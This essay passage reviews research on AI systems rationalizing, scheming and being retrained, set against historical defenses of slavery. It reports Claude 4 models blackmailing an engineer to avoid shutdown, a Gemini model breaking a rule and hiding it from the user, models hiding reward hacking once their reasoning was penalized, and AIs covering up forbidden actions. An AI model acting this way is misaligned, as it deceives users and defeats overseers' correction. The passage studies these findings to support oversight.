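The experiments so far can show whether AI systems reason the way a self-serving ruler would, and whether training can stop them. They don't test a ruler with a stake, because the models in them governed nobody and had no wealth or status to lose.

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small language model from Meta, toward one choice and then gave it written principles that called for the opposite. They had the model write out its reasoning before each answer. Over ten rounds of training in one of five settings, they rewarded it for complying with harmful requests drawn from a set of 300. In the other four, also over ten rounds, they rewarded it for consistently recommending a gamble, a safe option, an immediate payoff or a larger but later one.

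They then tested each trained model on about 60 new examples, instructing it to follow a "constitution" that contradicted its training. The more training a model had received, the less it followed the constitution's principles. The models played down the harm or reinterpreted a principle until it permitted what they had learned to do, and seldom rejected a principle openly. One model defended writing a racist essay on the grounds that it would anger people and so lead them to fight racism. James Henley Thornwell had similarly reinterpreted the Golden Rule to require masters to give slaves only what slaves could reasonably demand.

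Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, which means steering one's reasoning toward a conclusion one already wants or is disposed to reach. To measure it, Howe and Carroll had a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, score each piece of reasoning from 1 (entirely genuine) to 5 (entirely motivated). The scores rose steadily during training in all five settings. One of the researchers also scored 50 examples by hand and was within one point of the larger model's score on 46.

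The experiment's design may have encouraged excuses. In the four settings about gambles and payoffs, Howe and Carroll asked the model what it thought the right answer was before it worked through the principles, which invites anyone to defend their first answer. When they told the models simply to follow the principles, motivated reasoning usually still increased, though less smoothly. The experiment also used only one small model, and current systems are far more capable.

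The most informative result comes from the models trained on gambles. The model trained to be cautious argued its way around instructions to take risks, just as the model trained to take risks argued its way around instructions to be cautious. A preference for safe investments is no cause for guilt, and there was no sign that guilt played any part. A conflict between training and instructions was enough to produce text that reads like rationalization. Historians could likewise mistake a proslavery pamphlet for the work of a troubled conscience when its author was only repeating what he grew up with.

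### Signs of a settled answer

It is hard to tell from an argument alone whether its author reasoned to the conclusion or started from it. Researchers studying an AI system can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) used activations to predict when a model would rationalize.

Mirtaheri and Belkin tested three small models, Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B, on multiple-choice questions from four standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with a hint that favored one of the options. They counted a model's reasoning as motivated if it switched to the hinted option, but not if it would have chosen that option anyway. They excluded cases in which the written reasoning mentioned the hint, then trained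 a "probe," a statistical program that looks for patterns in the activations, to tell which of the remaining cases were motivated.

Before the model wrote any reasoning, the probe could predict whether it would switch. The probe's predictions were about as accurate as those of another AI model, GPT-5 nano, which read the full reasoning afterward. A probe applied at the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5 nano. For Qwen and Gemma, probes at that stage could also identify the hinted option more than 86 percent of the time, although the written reasoning never mentioned it.

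The early predictions suggest that the reasoning often had little influence on the answer, but they don't prove that the model had already chosen one. A model that is unsure about a question is probably more likely to follow any hint, and the probe may have detected that uncertainty. Following a hint can also be reasonable. One type of hint was that an expert favored the answer, and a sensible person would give that some weight, but it is wrong to then present the answer as the product of independent reasoning.

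Two details have closer parallels among human rulers. The most effective hint was a reply inserted into the conversation as if the model had already given it, which the model was then asked to explain. People who write an essay against their own opinion also tend to move toward the essay's position, although they, unlike the model, know they wrote the text themselves. Hints also swayed the models more often on common-sense questions than on algebra, where a wrong answer is harder to defend. Questions about how a ruler should treat subjects are much more like the common-sense ones.

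### Knowing violations and silent ones

An AI system can also break a rule without reinterpreting it. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?*, a forum post about a Google model, describes what the model did when a tool returned something unexpected. In its written reasoning, the model recognized a clear rule and saw that it could comply by refusing. It broke the rule anyway, hid this from the user and produced plausible justifications. This looks more like ordinary dishonesty than self-deception, although a single case from a demonstration program can't show how common such behavior is.

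If critics punish a system for admitting what it does, they may only teach it to stop admitting it. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, explain that Google avoids penalizing what its models write in their reasoning, and cite a training run in which Google accidentally penalized it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, and Cheng (2026) quotes its figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and produced no model that Google released. It penalized "reward hacking," taking shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly.

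During training, words associated with such shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run where the grading no longer covered the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the model to mention them less often in the first run.

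Virginia's laws against denying a master's rights also changed what people said more reliably than what they thought. There the people in power were silencing their critics, while at Google the people trying to correct the model accidentally taught it to keep quiet. A human ruler could also learn to keep quiet about his doubts if his critics denounce every admission of them as hypocrisy.

### What retraining can change

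The best evidence that developers can reform an AI system comes from Anthropic. Its Claude 4 models sometimes misbehaved in fictional tests that offered them an unethical way to reach a goal, and some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of training this behavior out of Claude Sonnet 4. The table shows how often the model misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

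| Additional training | Misbehavior |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples that also explain the ethical reasons | About 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of the same material | About 1% |
| A much smaller set of examples of advising people on their own dilemmas | About 1% |

Examples of good conduct without reasons helped surprisingly little, even though they closely resembled the tests. Examples in which the AI system advised a user facing a dilemma, and had nothing to gain from any particular answer, worked as well as a set of temptation examples 28 times as large. The advice examples also led to better behavior on a broader assessment of the model's conduct. Matthew Rabin similarly suggested that people may behave better if they settle on a moral principle before they know where their interest lies.

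In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on stories about AI systems that behaved admirably and on documents about Anthropic's constitution, which states how Claude should behave and why. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent. The stories were not about blackmail, so the model had apparently learned something more general than how to pass the test.

These results are encouraging because no critic of slavery ever changed so many decisions with so little effort. But a blackmail rate of 19 percent is still high, and the experiments also show that good behavior can be limited to familiar roles. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI system in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and his colleagues think that outside its familiar role the model relied on what it had learned earlier, partly from science fiction about dangerous machines.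 Governing a country would be a far less familiar role than any in these tests.

Anthropic's interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside models, are also cautious. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. He mentions that AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. He also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If systems put less of their thinking into words, developers will find it harder to tell a reformed system from one that has learned to look reformed, and methods like Mirtaheri and Belkin's probes will matter more.

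### Which ruler would be easier to reform

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger considers choosing between what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection and what a typical human would. He says it is a close call and that he would probably pick Claude, though he remains very worried about future systems. This is one expert's judgment about a hypothetical choice, and people who seize countries probably care more about power than the typical human in his comparison.

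The historical record suggests that a human ruler would probably find reasons to keep his position, especially if his advisers supplied them, though he might give it up if someone stronger forced him to. An AI ruler is harder to predict. It might not want to dominate anyone, or it might dominate people without needing to justify doing so.

The AI system has a clear advantage because people can examine and correct it before it has any power. Edward Coles decided against slavery as a student, before he owned anyone, and kept to that decision after he inherited slaves. Developers can try to give an AI system good principles at a similarly early stage and test whether it keeps them under temptation. But the tests so far involve small or fictional temptations, and a system that already ruled could refuse retraining.
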